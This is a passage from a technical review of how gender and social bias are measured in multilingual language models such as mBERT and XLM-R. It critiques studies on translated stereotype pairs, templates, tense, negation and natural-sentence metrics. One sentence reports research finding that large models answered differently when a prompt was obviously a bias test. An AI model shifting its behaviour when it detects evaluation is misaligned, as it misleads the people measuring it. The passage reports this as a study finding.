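|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the stereotypical sentence wins | 60% | 55% |
| Average absolute difference | 0.82 | 1.61 |

Doubling the noise makes the model look less biased by the percentage, which moves towards 50, but much more biased by the average absolute difference, which nearly doubles.

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, use a measure of the second kind. They machine-translated 1,042 items from CrowS-Pairs into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai. For each pair, they took the absolute difference between the two sentence scores $\text{PS}(s_k)$ and $\text{PS}(\bar{s}_k)$, and then divided the average by $W$, the typical size of the model's sentence scores:

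$$\text{NBS}_L = \frac{1}{W} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \text{PS}(s_k) - \text{PS}(\bar{s}_k) \right|$$

These are the results for gender, where 0 means no difference between the sentences. Qwen 2.5 is a generative model:

| Language | mBERT | XLM-R | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.57 | 41.31 | 11.99 |
| Chinese | 58.19 | 43.24 | 25.76 |
| Russian | 53.27 | 37.11 | 14.77 |
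| Indonesian | 59.42 | 38.72 | 24.95 |
| Thai | 74.84 | 55.15 | 13.01 |

Zhou and Lu attribute Qwen's low Thai score to poor comprehension of the language, and the high Thai scores of mBERT and XLM-R to increased bias from a shortage of Thai training text. Both explanations are possible, since a weak model can give nearly the same prediction for every sentence, which lowers the score, or erratic predictions, which raise it. But if a shortage of text can lead to either a low or a high score, the score cannot show how biased a model is in Thai.

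The correction doesn't solve this, because $W$ is an average over all five languages. It puts different models on a more similar scale but doesn't remove differences in scale between languages. Each sentence score is a sum over tokens, so a language whose words split into many pieces can have larger differences for that reason alone. The comparison with generative models is also doubtful, because Zhou and Lu had to use those models' raw scores in place of log probabilities.

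Zhou and Lu also conclude that Russian shows stronger gender bias than the other languages, probably because it marks gender on nouns, adjectives and verbs. This holds for two of their six models, XGLM and Gemma 3. For XLM-R, Russian has the lowest gender score of the five languages.

### Ranking English, French and Dutch

Strazda and Spanakis (2025), in *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, compared models that were each built for one language. They translated CrowS-Pairs into Dutch with Google Translate, had two native speakers review the result, and removed 45 pairs. They adapted others, for example by replacing African Americans with Moroccans. The scores are the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the more stereotypical sentence:

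| Model | Language of the test | All pairs | Gender pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | English | 61.45 | 60.23 |
| RoBERTa large | English | 65.14 | 57.53 |
| CamemBERT | French | 58.30 | 59.00 |
| FlauBERT | French | 55.02 | 48.28 |
| BERTje | Dutch | 54.82 | 51.53 |
| RobBERT | Dutch | 54.82 | 53.44 |
| mBERT | Dutch | 52.43 | 52.29 |

Strazda and Spanakis conclude that English models are the most biased and Dutch ones the least. The difference between the French model FlauBERT and the Dutch models is only 0.2 points, or about three sentence pairs, and FlauBERT has the lowest gender score of all. The models differ in size and training text as well as language, and the three tests contain different sentences.

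The ranking of languages changes when the same model is used for each. On gender pairs, mBERT scored 46.2% in English and 48.0% in French in the study by Névéol and colleagues, and 52.3% here in Dutch. Dutch now scores highest, although all three scores are within the margin of error of 50%. The ranking therefore seems to depend at least partly on the choice of models.

### DisCo in six Indian languages

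Vashishtha and colleagues designed their version of DisCo, which compares a model's completions for male and female names, for several languages from the start. They chose names to fit each language. They collected surnames typical of its speakers, used these to pick first names from a large Indian list, and converted the names into the local script. Because Hindi verbs can change with gender, they machine-translated each frame once with a male name and once with a female one before native speakers corrected both. These were the scores before any attempt to reduce bias. IndicBERT is a small model for 12 Indian languages:

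| Language | XLM-R base | mBERT | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Punjabi | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tamil | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gujarati | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Marathi | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

XLM-R scores lower than mBERT in English and Hindi but higher in the other five languages. Which model is more biased therefore depends on the language, and ranking them by their English scores would give the wrong order for most of the Indian languages.

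The high scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model may complete a sentence differently for two names because one is rarer, splits into more tokens or belongs to a famous person. Two names of the same gender could differ in these ways too. Running DisCo on pairs of male names and on pairs of female names would provide a baseline and show how much of a score like 0.94 comes from gender. If the baseline in Bengali were 0.90, a score of 0.94 would be little evidence of gender bias.

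Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias through counterfactual data augmentation, which trains the model further on sentences with the gendered words swapped. Training on swapped English text lowered XLM-R's English score from 0.78 to 0.61, but its average over the six Indian languages fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. For mBERT, the English score fell from 0.88 to 0.68, while the Indian average rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83. Training on swapped text in all six Indian languages lowered XLM-R's Indian average further, to 0.77. A multilingual model's bias can therefore differ between languages, and a test in one language does not measure it for the others.

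### Adjectives next to politicians' names

Stańczak and colleagues avoided most translation problems by placing a mask next to a politician's name, with almost no other text, and recording which adjectives and verbs the model predicted. They took about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, and wrote the names as they appear in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The multilingual models were mBERT, XLM-R and the earlier XLM. Before counting, they reduced every predicted word to its basic form so that a feminine adjective ending would not count as a gender difference.

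To find words linked to one gender, they used pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, g) = \ln \frac{p(w \mid g)}{p(w)}$$

The value is positive if word $w$ appears more often next to politicians of gender $g$ than next to politicians in general. In English-only models, "divorced" scored 1.5 for women and −2.4 for men, and "blonde" scored 1.7 and −2.2. The multilingual models similarly linked women to "beautiful" and "sweet" in English, French and Chinese, and linked men to words such as "knowledgeable" and "serious". The 67 or so non-binary politicians were too few to show a pattern.

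The sample has about four men for every woman, which limits these values. A word that appears only next to women can reach about 1.7, but a word that appears only next to men cannot exceed 0.2, because men make up most of the average. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that models often use "male" words for women but seldom use "female" words for men. The imbalance in the sample may explain part of this difference, since it makes "female" words stand out more.

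They then used a statistical model that combined gender, word choice and sentiment to find the 100 adjectives most typical of each gender, and checked how many were negative. The figures below follow from their published estimates for mBERT:

| Language | Negative adjectives, men | Negative adjectives, women | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.1% | 30.2% | −9.9 |
| Chinese | 27.9% | 27.1% | −0.8 |
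| Russian | 29.4% | 30.4% | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 27.9% | 29.4% | 1.5 |
| Arabic | 31.0% | 32.7% | 1.7 |
| Hindi | 29.9% | 34.6% | 4.7 |
| French | 33.4% | 38.9% | 5.5 |

Stańczak and colleagues report that, across the multilingual models, English descriptions of women were more positive than those of men, and the adjectives typical of men were more often negative. The opposite was true in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. In Russian, words describing women were more polarised, and Chinese showed no significant pattern. Larger models were not significantly more biased than smaller ones.

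The last column, which subtracts the men's percentage from the women's, is more informative than the other two. The separate percentages depend on which words a language's sentiment lexicon lists as negative, and the researchers had to build each lexicon from different sources. The French lexicon performed worst in tests on labelled sentences, and the Hindi and Chinese ones also had weaknesses. Subtraction removes errors that affect men and women equally, but errors in particular words such as "pregnant" or "militant" would remain. The direction of a large difference is therefore fairly credible, but its exact size is not. The researchers also used only the top 20 adjectives per name for English, instead of the top 100.

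### Are multilingual models less biased?

Several studies, including *UnMASKed* and the Maltese study *From Measurement to Mitigation*, have reported that multilingual models are less biased than monolingual ones. The Maltese study compared BERT with mBERT on English data, and BERTu with mBERTu on Maltese data. BERTu is a monolingual Maltese model, and mBERTu is mBERT with further training on Maltese.

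The study used CrowS-Pairs and the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, a version of WEAT that places the words in sentences and compares their vectors. A higher score means more bias on both:

| Model | Language | CrowS-Pairs | Average SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 60.50 | 0.620 |
| mBERT | English | 52.53 | 1.030 |
| BERTu | Maltese | 55.40 | 0.530 |
| mBERTu | Maltese | 51.20 | 0.540 |

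mBERT looks less biased than BERT on sentence pairs but considerably more biased on the vector test. In Maltese, the multilingual model also scores lower on sentence pairs, while the SEAT scores are nearly identical. The two tests do not cover the same ground, since CrowS-Pairs includes nine kinds of bias and the SEAT tests chosen here concern gender. They also responded differently when the researchers tried to reduce bias. Counterfactual data augmentation lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 60.50 to 55.60 but raised its SEAT score from 0.620 to 0.752.

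*From Measurement to Mitigation* nonetheless concludes that the monolingual models are more biased, and suggests that training on diverse text in many languages gives multilingual models more general representations. Plots of the word vectors seemed to support this. In BERTu, the feminine word for "doctor" was closer to "incompetent" and the masculine word closer to "competent", while mBERTu showed a more even pattern. But the plots cover only three job titles, and the researchers acknowledge that interpreting them is subjective. They also acknowledge that the effect of multilingual training remains an open question.

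If mBERT models the language less accurately, that would also explain the CrowS-Pairs results, because noise moves the score towards 50%. This explanation is plausible for English as well as Maltese, since mBERT shares its parameters among 104 languages. The training data also differed, as BERT trained on books and Wikipedia, while mBERT trained on Wikipedia alone. BERT could have picked up more stereotypes from the books, in which case the number of languages would not explain the difference in scores. The high SEAT score is some evidence that mBERT has learned gender associations, but earlier work found vector tests unreliable on BERT-type models.

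The best way to tell whether a low bias score reflects weaker stereotypes or weak prediction is to add control pairs that have a right answer unrelated to stereotypes. For example, "The nurse works in a hospital" should score higher than "The nurse works in a volcano", and "The queen lost her crown" should score higher than "The queen lost his crown". The controls should be about as difficult as the stereotype pairs, because almost any model could pass very easy ones. If mBERT does as well as BERT on the controls but has a lower bias score, it has probably learned weaker stereotypes. If mBERT is also closer to 50% than BERT on the controls, its low bias score may reflect weak prediction.

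A more compute-intensive control would be to train two models of the same design on the same English text, adding other languages to the training data of only one. Researchers could compare the models' bias at the point where both predict new English sentences equally well. This would directly test whether adding the other languages reduces bias.

Other evidence does little to support the general claim. In Norwegian, further training on local text made a model derived from mBERT match real workforce patterns better, as expected if the weak-model explanation is right. In Dutch, mBERT preferred the gender stereotype in 137 of 262 pairs, BERTje in 135 and RobBERT in 140, which is practically a tie.

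*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) shows that comparisons between monolingual and multilingual versions of a model can depend heavily on the test sentences. It found no notable difference in bias on items translated from English, but on items collected from the German LGBTQ community, German BERT was much more biased than multilingual BERT (mBERT). The study suggests that German BERT had absorbed more of the local stereotypes. If so, German BERT is more biased in German, but mBERT's lower score comes from having learned less about German culture.

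*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) compared multilingual versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, with the English-only original on the same English images. A score for how unevenly the model linked men and women to crime rose from 0.23 in the original to 0.88 in a version with a text encoder based on XLM-R, and to 2.58 in another multilingual version. The models were trained differently, so the extra languages may not be the cause, but the result is hard to reconcile with the usual claim that multilingual training generally reduces bias.

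The evidence supports only the claim that mBERT often scores close to 50% on stereotype pairs. It is still unclear whether this reflects weaker stereotypes or weaker language skills, and the result may not hold for XLM-R.

### Comparisons that are easier to defend

The safest comparison is between models in the same language on the same sentences, which keeps the translation, stereotypes and occupation list constant. Tokenization and language ability can still differ, so researchers should score whole words and report results on the control pairs next to the bias score. They should also use a paired statistical test, which is based on the items where the two models disagree. Two models can both score 52% while preferring different sentences.

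Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Debias*, provide data for this kind of comparison. They translated CrowS-Pairs with the translation service DeepL and reported how far each model's gender score was from 50:

| Model | German | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 8.48 | 2.50 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 4.71 |
| XLM-R | 7.35 | 8.33 | 8.60 | 3.56 | 6.96 |

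XLM-R is further from 50 in Chinese and Spanish, mBERT is slightly further in German, and the two are tied in Japanese. The average does not show these differences. Distance from 50 also does not show direction, since a distance of 8 can mean either 58% or 42%. A model that chose at random would typically be about 2.5 points from 50, rather than 0, on a test with 262 pairs, the number of gender items in the English original.

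For comparisons across languages, rankings are more reliable than levels. A researcher can rank the same jobs from most female to most male in each language and then measure how well the rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of job $i$ and $n$ is the number of jobs:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here are invented scores for five jobs, with negative values leaning female:

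| Job | English score | Finnish score | English rank | Finnish rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −1.1 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher | −0.4 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Doctor | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Plumber | 1.3 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |

The English scores are much more spread out, but the rankings differ only in the order of teacher and doctor. The sum of squared differences is 2, which gives a correlation of $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The model has learned nearly the same order in both languages, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing whether a score of 0.3 in Finnish is equivalent to 1.3 in English.

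Comparing job rankings between languages works only if the offset and slope are the same for every job within a language, so the job titles should have similar numbers of tokens and must not reveal gender. A low correlation can also come from noise, which the researcher can check for by splitting the templates into two halves and ranking the jobs separately with each. For example, if the two Finnish rankings don't match, a difference between the Finnish and English rankings is not evidence about Finnish stereotypes.

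### Newer multilingual encoders

Researchers have been slow to apply these probes to newer encoders. Liang and colleagues still tested mBERT and XLM-R in 2026, and Hossain and colleagues focused on English models such as BERT and DistilBERT in late 2025. *EuroGEST* tested only generative models. There seems to be no published gender probe of mmBERT or EuroBERT.

Testing mmBERT, which was trained on far more text and many more languages than mBERT, could help to settle the argument over why mBERT scores near 50%. If the reason is that mBERT is weak in many languages, mmBERT should show clearer stereotypes in the languages it has learned better. If diversity of languages reduces bias, mmBERT should stay close to 50% on stereotype pairs while doing well on the controls.

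## How wording and artificial sentences change the result

When Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal changed "is a" to "works as a" in their Norwegian probes, XLM-R's score for recognising male jobs fell by about half, though most people would treat the two phrases as equivalent. A probe score depends on the template's wording as well as on the model, and a researcher who tries only one wording can't separate their effects. Templates may also mislead because they are artificial, in that few people write sentences as short and bare as "She is a nurse".

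### Tense

Touileb (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes*, tested small changes to a single frame, "[pronoun] works as a [occupation]". She used 353 Norwegian occupations with a clear majority of women or men, and translated them for the English version. The frame appeared in the present, the past and two future forms. Four Norwegian and four English models filled the gap, and she recorded which pronoun had the higher probability for each job. The table shows how many jobs changed pronoun compared with the present tense, and which way most of them moved:

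| Model | "worked as" | "will work as" | "is going to work as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 20.4%, to male | 17.0%, to female | 9.6%, to female |
| NorBERT2 | 33.7%, to male | 12.2%, to male | 15.3%, to male |
| NB-BERT base | 9.9%, to male | 14.4%, to female | 16.1%, to female |
| NB-BERT large | 5.7%, to female | 7.1%, to female | 7.1%, to female |
| BERT base | 8.4%, to male | 2.9%, to female | 4.0%, to male |
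| BERT large | 17.0%, to male | 7.5%, to male | 6.1%, to male |
| RoBERTa base | 9.5%, to male | 10.1%, to male | 11.0%, to male |
| RoBERTa large | 7.2%, to male | 8.9%, to male | 10.4%, to male |

The largest change was in NorBERT2, where the past tense changed the preferred pronoun for 119 jobs, 116 of them (97%) from "hun" (she) to "han" (he). The past tense favoured men in every model except NB-BERT large. The future tense favoured women in three of the four Norwegian models, but mostly favoured men in the English ones.

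Some of the difference between tenses may be reasonable. Men held more of these jobs in the past, and Touileb suggests that texts about the future may discuss women entering jobs that were once closed to them. If so, past-tense and future-tense probes measure different associations, and neither is wrong. But a difference in tense can't explain why English BERT base moved towards women with "will work as" and towards men with "is going to work as", which mean nearly the same thing. Few jobs changed in either case, so the shifts may also be partly due to chance.

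The percentages don't show how far the probabilities moved. A job counts as changed if "he" rises from 49% to 51% of the two pronouns' combined probability, but not if it rises from 55% to 95%. A model that gives the two pronouns nearly equal probability for many jobs will therefore look very sensitive to tense. Touileb also didn't correct for the prior, which is the pronoun's probability when the job is masked too. The log probability bias score includes this correction, so it should stay the same if the past tense makes "he" likelier by the same factor for every job and when the job is masked.

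### Negation

Touileb also compared each frame with its negative, such as "[pronoun] does not work as a [occupation]". She concludes that negation has little effect, in line with earlier evidence that language models handle it poorly. If so, a model may link "she" with nursing whether or not the sentence is negated. A high probability for "she" would then show only that "she" and "nurse" tend to occur together, not that the model treats nurses as likely to be women.

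Touileb's detailed results don't fit the first part of this conclusion. Negation changed the preferred pronoun for 17% of jobs on average, compared with 11% for a change of tense. In NorBERT2, adding "ikke" (not) to the present-tense frame changed the pronoun for 203 of the 353 jobs (57.5%), more than any change of tense did in any model. She reports that fewer than 16% of jobs changed in 24 of the 32 comparisons, but her tables show this for only 21.

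The direction of the changes is better evidence that models don't understand "not". A model that understood it might move female-dominated jobs towards "he" and male-dominated jobs towards "she". Instead, nearly all the changes within a model usually went the same way. In NorBERT2, every job that changed moved towards "han" ("he"), and in NB-BERT base nearly every one moved towards "hun" ("she"). Negation seems to have shifted each model's overall preference between the pronouns without reversing its associations with particular jobs. This evidence is incomplete, because a model that already prefers "hun" for almost every job can only move towards "han".

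### Paraphrases

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded existing templates without changing their basic meaning. They wrote the new versions by hand before testing them and did not search for wordings that would produce extreme results. A group of language-processing researchers voted on which versions to keep.

For masked models, they started from Kurita's frame "[person] is [attribute]" and her lists of positive and negative traits. They calculated the log probability bias score for RoBERTa base and counted the traits that leaned male:

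| Frame | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [attribute] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [attribute] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [attribute] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four new frames | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The other two frames were "[person] tends to be [attribute]" and "[person] is prone to being [attribute]". Given the overall averages, these two must have averaged about 69% for positive traits and 74% for negative ones. Depending on the frame, a researcher could therefore report that RoBERTa links nearly all traits with women or that it links most of them with men.

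Seshadri and colleagues describe the change for negative traits, from 21.1% to 55.3%, as a 162% increase in the bias measurement. An even split on this measure is 50%, so the original frame showed a strong female lean and the average of the new frames is close to balanced. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the model looked more biased. The new average is also misleading because it combines frames that lean strongly in opposite directions.

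Within each frame, the percentages for positive and negative traits are similar, so the wording seems to set a general lean that depends little on the trait. Correcting for the prior should remove this lean, but it did not here. The prior comes from a different masked sentence in each frame, so each frame probably has its own zero point. The correction is therefore not enough to make frames comparable.

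The test covers one English model and only four new frames. Also, "is prone to being" normally introduces something bad. Results from another task suggest that some frames are more stable than others. Seshadri and colleagues trained RoBERTa to rate the emotion in a sentence, then reworded seven frames from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the source of BEC-Pro's person words. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion about gender. Nine of these turned a significant difference into a non-significant one, three did the opposite, and one reversed the direction. For two of the seven original frames, every rewording gave the same conclusion as the original.

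### Frames meant to be neutral

One response is to use frames with almost no content, such as "This is the [word]". Researchers call these frames semantically bleached because they are meant to add no meaning of their own. If they added none, they should all give similar results.

Delobelle and colleagues compared eleven sentence frames on English BERT base. They drew 20 random sets of occupations and calculated a bias score for each set with each frame, using a version of SEAT, which compares sentence vectors. They then measured how well the frames agreed on which sets were more biased. Only 20 of the 55 correlations between frames were statistically significant, and three of those were negative. "The [word] is a person" had a correlation of −0.48 with "It is the [word]", so sets that looked more biased with one frame tended to look less biased with the other.

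Agreement improved when the vector for the person word replaced the vector for the whole sentence. Of the 55 correlations, 34 were then significant, all of them positive and some as high as 0.97. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the method of extracting vectors, a step that a probe based on predicted probabilities doesn't need.

They also compared predicted probabilities directly, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution over a set of gendered words in each frame from its distribution in "This is the [word]". Most bleached frames had a divergence of 0.05 to 0.22. But "The [word] is a [MASK]", which also counts as bleached, had a divergence of 0.83, higher than the 0.72 for "The [word] is a nurse with superior technical skills". This matters for masked probes because researchers calculate the prior with a sentence that closely resembles the 0.83 frame,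 and masking the job does not make that sentence neutral.

### When metrics disagree

Delobelle and colleagues then compared complete bias metrics, each with its own templates and word lists, on five models: BERT base and large, RoBERTa base, DistilBERT and mBERT. Metrics that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly. Three vector-based metrics agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89. The log probability bias score correlated negatively with all three, between −0.14 and −0.49.

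With only five models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.88 to be significant in the usual test, so the negative values could easily be chance. The results do show that researchers can't assume two metrics are interchangeable. Delobelle and colleagues recommend combining several metrics, including at least one that doesn't rely on vectors, such as DisCo or the log probability bias score.

Replacing probabilities with a more realistic task doesn't solve the problem either. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared probability-based metrics with ones that ask a model whether one sentence follows from another. The two kinds correlated very weakly with each other, as did different versions of the entailment metric. The entailment metrics were better at detecting bias that remained after attempts to remove it, but they also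 seemed more sensitive to wording.

### Measuring bias in natural sentences

Kaneko and colleagues object to templates for a different reason. They argue that an invented sentence doesn't reflect how people normally use words, so the model's response to it may not reflect what it has learned from real text. Their alternative, the Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) score, uses real sentences and needs no annotation in the target language. It requires only a list of English gendered words and a parallel corpus, which is a collection of English sentences matched with their translations. The method has three steps:

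1. Find English sentences that contain a male word, such as "he" or "father", and others that contain a female word. Discard sentences with both. The translations of these sentences form a male group and a female group in the target language.
2. Give each translation to the model and calculate its AULA score, which measures how well the model predicts the words of an unmasked sentence.
3. Compare every male sentence with every female sentence and count how often the male one scores higher. Comparisons between similar sentences count for more.

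With $T_m$ for a male sentence, $T_f$ for a female one, $A$ for the AULA score and $C$ for the similarity between the two sentences, the result is:

$$\text{MBE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{T_m} \sum_{T_f} C(T_m, T_f)\, \mathbb{1}[A(T_m) > A(T_f)]}{\sum_{T_m} \sum_{T_f} C(T_m, T_f)}$$

The similarity comes from the model's own vectors for the two sentences. Here is an invented example with two sentences in each group:

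| Comparison | Similarity | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Male 1 and female 1 | 0.9 | Male |
| Male 1 and female 2 | 0.5 | Male |
| Male 2 and female 1 | 0.8 | Female |
| Male 2 and female 2 | 0.4 | Male |

The male sentence scores higher in three of the four comparisons, or 75%. Weighting the comparisons by similarity lowers this to (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 2.6, or 69%, because the female sentence scores higher in one of the closer matches.

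A score above 50 means that the model prefers the male sentences, because the formula counts how often the male sentence wins. One passage in the paper reverses this and describes scores above 50 as a bias towards women, but a later passage gives the correct interpretation.

Kaneko and colleagues applied the method to one monolingual model in each of eight languages, using translated TED talks and news articles. An asterisk marks results they report as significantly different from random choice:

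| Language | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.7* | 54.4* |
| German | 54.7* | 55.1* |
| Russian | 54.6* | 51.0 |
| Japanese | 54.5* | 51.0 |
| Portuguese | 53.1* | 55.0* |
| Chinese | 52.9* | 51.8* |
| Indonesian | 52.4* | 50.5 |
| Spanish | 51.4* | 51.7* |

All sixteen scores are above 50, and Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the models have learned gender bias in all eight languages. They did not test mBERT or XLM-R in these languages, so the table does not show how a multilingual model's bias varies across languages.

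The scores also depend on the source of the sentences. The Japanese and Russian models lean male on TED talks but are close to even on news. Natural text reduces the problem of strange wording, but the choice of corpus can also change the result. Yu and colleagues later removed the need for parallel text by searching for gendered words directly in the target language. This makes many more corpora available, but choosing between them is no easier.

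To validate MBE, Kaneko and colleagues tested eleven models, including mBERT, on the English gender sentences from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. They scored the sentences once as matched pairs and once with MBE, which ignores the pairing. Across the models, the two scores had linear correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for a baseline that paired male and female sentences at random. The two scores fell on the same side of 50 in 72% of cases. MBE captures part of what the matched pairs measure, but it can easily give the wrong direction of bias for an individual model.

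### Do templates overestimate bias?

The main evidence against templates comes from a comparison in Japanese and Russian. Native speakers translated the 262 gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs into both languages. Kaneko and colleagues scored these translations both as pairs and with MBE, and also scored a machine-translated version.

They also wrote two templates per language and filled them with five pairs of person words and a list of occupations from Wikipedia, which gave about 6,400 Japanese and 1,500 Russian sentences. One Japanese template means "[person] is a [occupation]", and the other means "[person] is interested in [occupation]". These are the scores for the four Japanese and two Russian models:

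| Model | Human-translated pairs | Machine-translated pairs | MBE | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese base, subwords | 52.67 | 49.24 | 54.89 | 88.31 |
| Japanese large, subwords | 56.87 | 52.67 | 55.85 | 82.13 |
| Japanese base, characters | 48.47 | 54.20 | 52.69 | 64.63 |
| Japanese large, characters | 55.73 | 45.80 | 50.60 | 45.40 |
| Russian, Wikipedia and news | 46.95 | 49.62 | 46.05 | 34.87 |
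| Russian, subtitles and social media | 48.85 | 50.38 | 48.82 | 63.51 |

The first model's bias score is 88.31 with templates, 52.67 with human-translated pairs and 54.89 with MBE. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that templates overestimate bias because the template sentences are simple and artificial. They acknowledge that the template scores are not directly comparable with the others because the sentences are different.

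The scores may not even measure the same kind of preference. On the human-translated pairs, the score is the percentage of cases where the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, which can be about a man or a woman. For example, "The man is intelligent" and "The woman is careless" both count as stereotypical. A model that always preferred the sentence about a man would choose the stereotypical sentence in the first pair but not in the second, so it could score 50 despite always favouring men.

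MBE counts preferences for the male sentence. For the templates, the paper uses the formula for stereotypical sentences but doesn't explain which sentence is the stereotypical one for each of the 644 Japanese occupations. If it is always the male one, a score of 88.31 means the model nearly always gives a higher probability to "he" or "father" than to "she" or "mother". This could simply reflect how common the words are, which the score doesn't correct for.

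Suppose instead that the templates and MBE both measure a preference for male sentences. The gap between 88.31 and 54.89 is still large, but the way the two methods count could produce much of it. In a template pair, the two sentences differ only in the person word, so a small preference for "he" decides the result almost every time. MBE compares sentences about different topics, and the topic often matters more than the gender. Suppose the male sentence has an average advantage of 0.25, and the differences between scores follow a normal distribution:

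| | Standard deviation | Male sentence wins |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform templates | 0.2 | 89% |
| Varied natural sentences | 2.0 | 55% |

Both rows have the same average preference and differ only in variation. The numbers are invented, but in this example a gap like the one in Japanese arises even though the templates don't exaggerate the bias. Averaging the size of the differences instead of counting wins would help test this explanation.

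The pattern across models is also less clear than the first row suggests. Template scores were usually further from 50 than scores from the human-translated pairs, but in either direction. Templates gave the lower score for one Japanese and one Russian model, and the two Russian models leaned in opposite directions on identical templates.

MBE's scores are close to those from the human-translated pairs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all the scores from both methods are near 50. For the Japanese models, the two differ by 3.1 points on average, while guessing 50 for every model would miss the human-translated scores by 4.2 points on average. The paper marks all six human-translated scores as significantly different from random choice, including 48.85, or 128 of 262 pairs. The usual margin of error is about six points, so only 56.87 is clearly different from 50.

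This experiment therefore doesn't show that templates overestimate bias. A fairer test would take natural sentences about occupations, shorten each one to a template with the same job and the same person words, and apply the same score to both versions. Any difference would come from the wording. This experiment does give a good reason to avoid machine translation, which moved the scores of three of the four Japanese models to the other side of 50. Kaneko and colleagues found that the translation system could introduce gender bias into the sentences.

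### Stating what people usually leave out

A template can also be artificial because it mentions something that writers normally omit. People tend to mention a person's group when it is unexpected, as in "female CEO", and to omit it when it matches the default. Linguists call the form with the extra word "marked", a term Bartl and colleagues also used for German feminine job titles.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found a result that this habit might explain. They mainly studied race in English. Their templates add a racial term to a sentence, and the model has to classify the sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One set adapts natural sentences from Wikipedia, such as a definition of a cartoonist, by adding the term before the job. For each group $X$, they calculated how far its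 rate of a given error was from the average across groups:

$$d(X) = \text{FPR}(X) - \overline{\text{FPR}}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) for the label "negative" is the percentage of positive or neutral sentences that the model wrongly classifies as negative. In most models, this error was more common than average for sentences that described someone as White. Those sentences were also less likely than average to be wrongly labeled positive. Taken literally, the results suggest that the models are biased against White people, often in much the same way as against African Americans.

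Kohankhaki and colleagues consider this implausible. They conjecture that the errors occur because phrases such as "White cartoonist" are unusual in English text, where writers rarely state that someone is White. Testing this properly would require training a new model on text that mentions every group with equal consistency, which would be very expensive.

Most of the models tested were generative, but two sizes of RoBERTa were among those with the largest differences between groups. A smaller test of gender used only generative models. Sentences that explicitly described someone as male showed a similar pattern, though the differences were less often significant.

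The problem should be smaller for pronoun probes, because "he" and "she" always indicate gender and neither is an unusual addition. It matters more for templates that add a gendered adjective or noun. In "the [MASK] nurse", for example, a model could give "male" a higher probability than "female" because most nurses are women and writers mention gender mainly when the nurse is a man. The probe would then show the opposite of the stereotype. Probes for languages without gendered pronouns are especially prone to this, since they often have to add a word such as "woman" where speakers would normally leave gender out.

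Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest including a version that mentions no group, such as "a CEO" next to "a White CEO". If the model treats every explicit label differently from the plain version, some of the effect probably comes from naming a group at all. The plain version isn't a perfect baseline, because it can refer to members of any group.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that large language models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt was obviously a test for gender bias. One suggested cause is training that rewards socially desirable answers. mBERT and XLM-R had no such training, so they are unlikely to show this effect.

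### The case for templates

The main advantage of a template is that it controls how sentences differ. "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" differ in one word, so only that word can explain a difference in their scores. Natural sentences about men and women also differ in topic, length and style, and these differences can affect the score, as Yu and colleagues concluded about one of their metrics.

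A template also lets a researcher compare occupations directly, including rare ones, by placing each in the same sentence. Natural text may contain thousands of sentences about doctors and very few about roofers, and the two sets will cover different subjects.

Artificial wording also matters less if it affects both genders equally. An odd frame may lower the probability of "he" and "she" by the same factor, which cancels out when the researcher compares them. Seshadri's results show that the effect often doesn't cancel out, since changing the frame shifted the balance between male and female words. The ranking of jobs may change less from frame to frame than the overall lean toward one gender, but neither Touileb nor Seshadri and colleagues report whether the order of jobs or traits stayed the same.

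Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, also found that results were extremely sensitive to template design, and recommended natural sentences instead. Using both is often better, because if a model links nurses with women in both, strange wording or the choice of corpus is unlikely to explain the result.

### Using many frames

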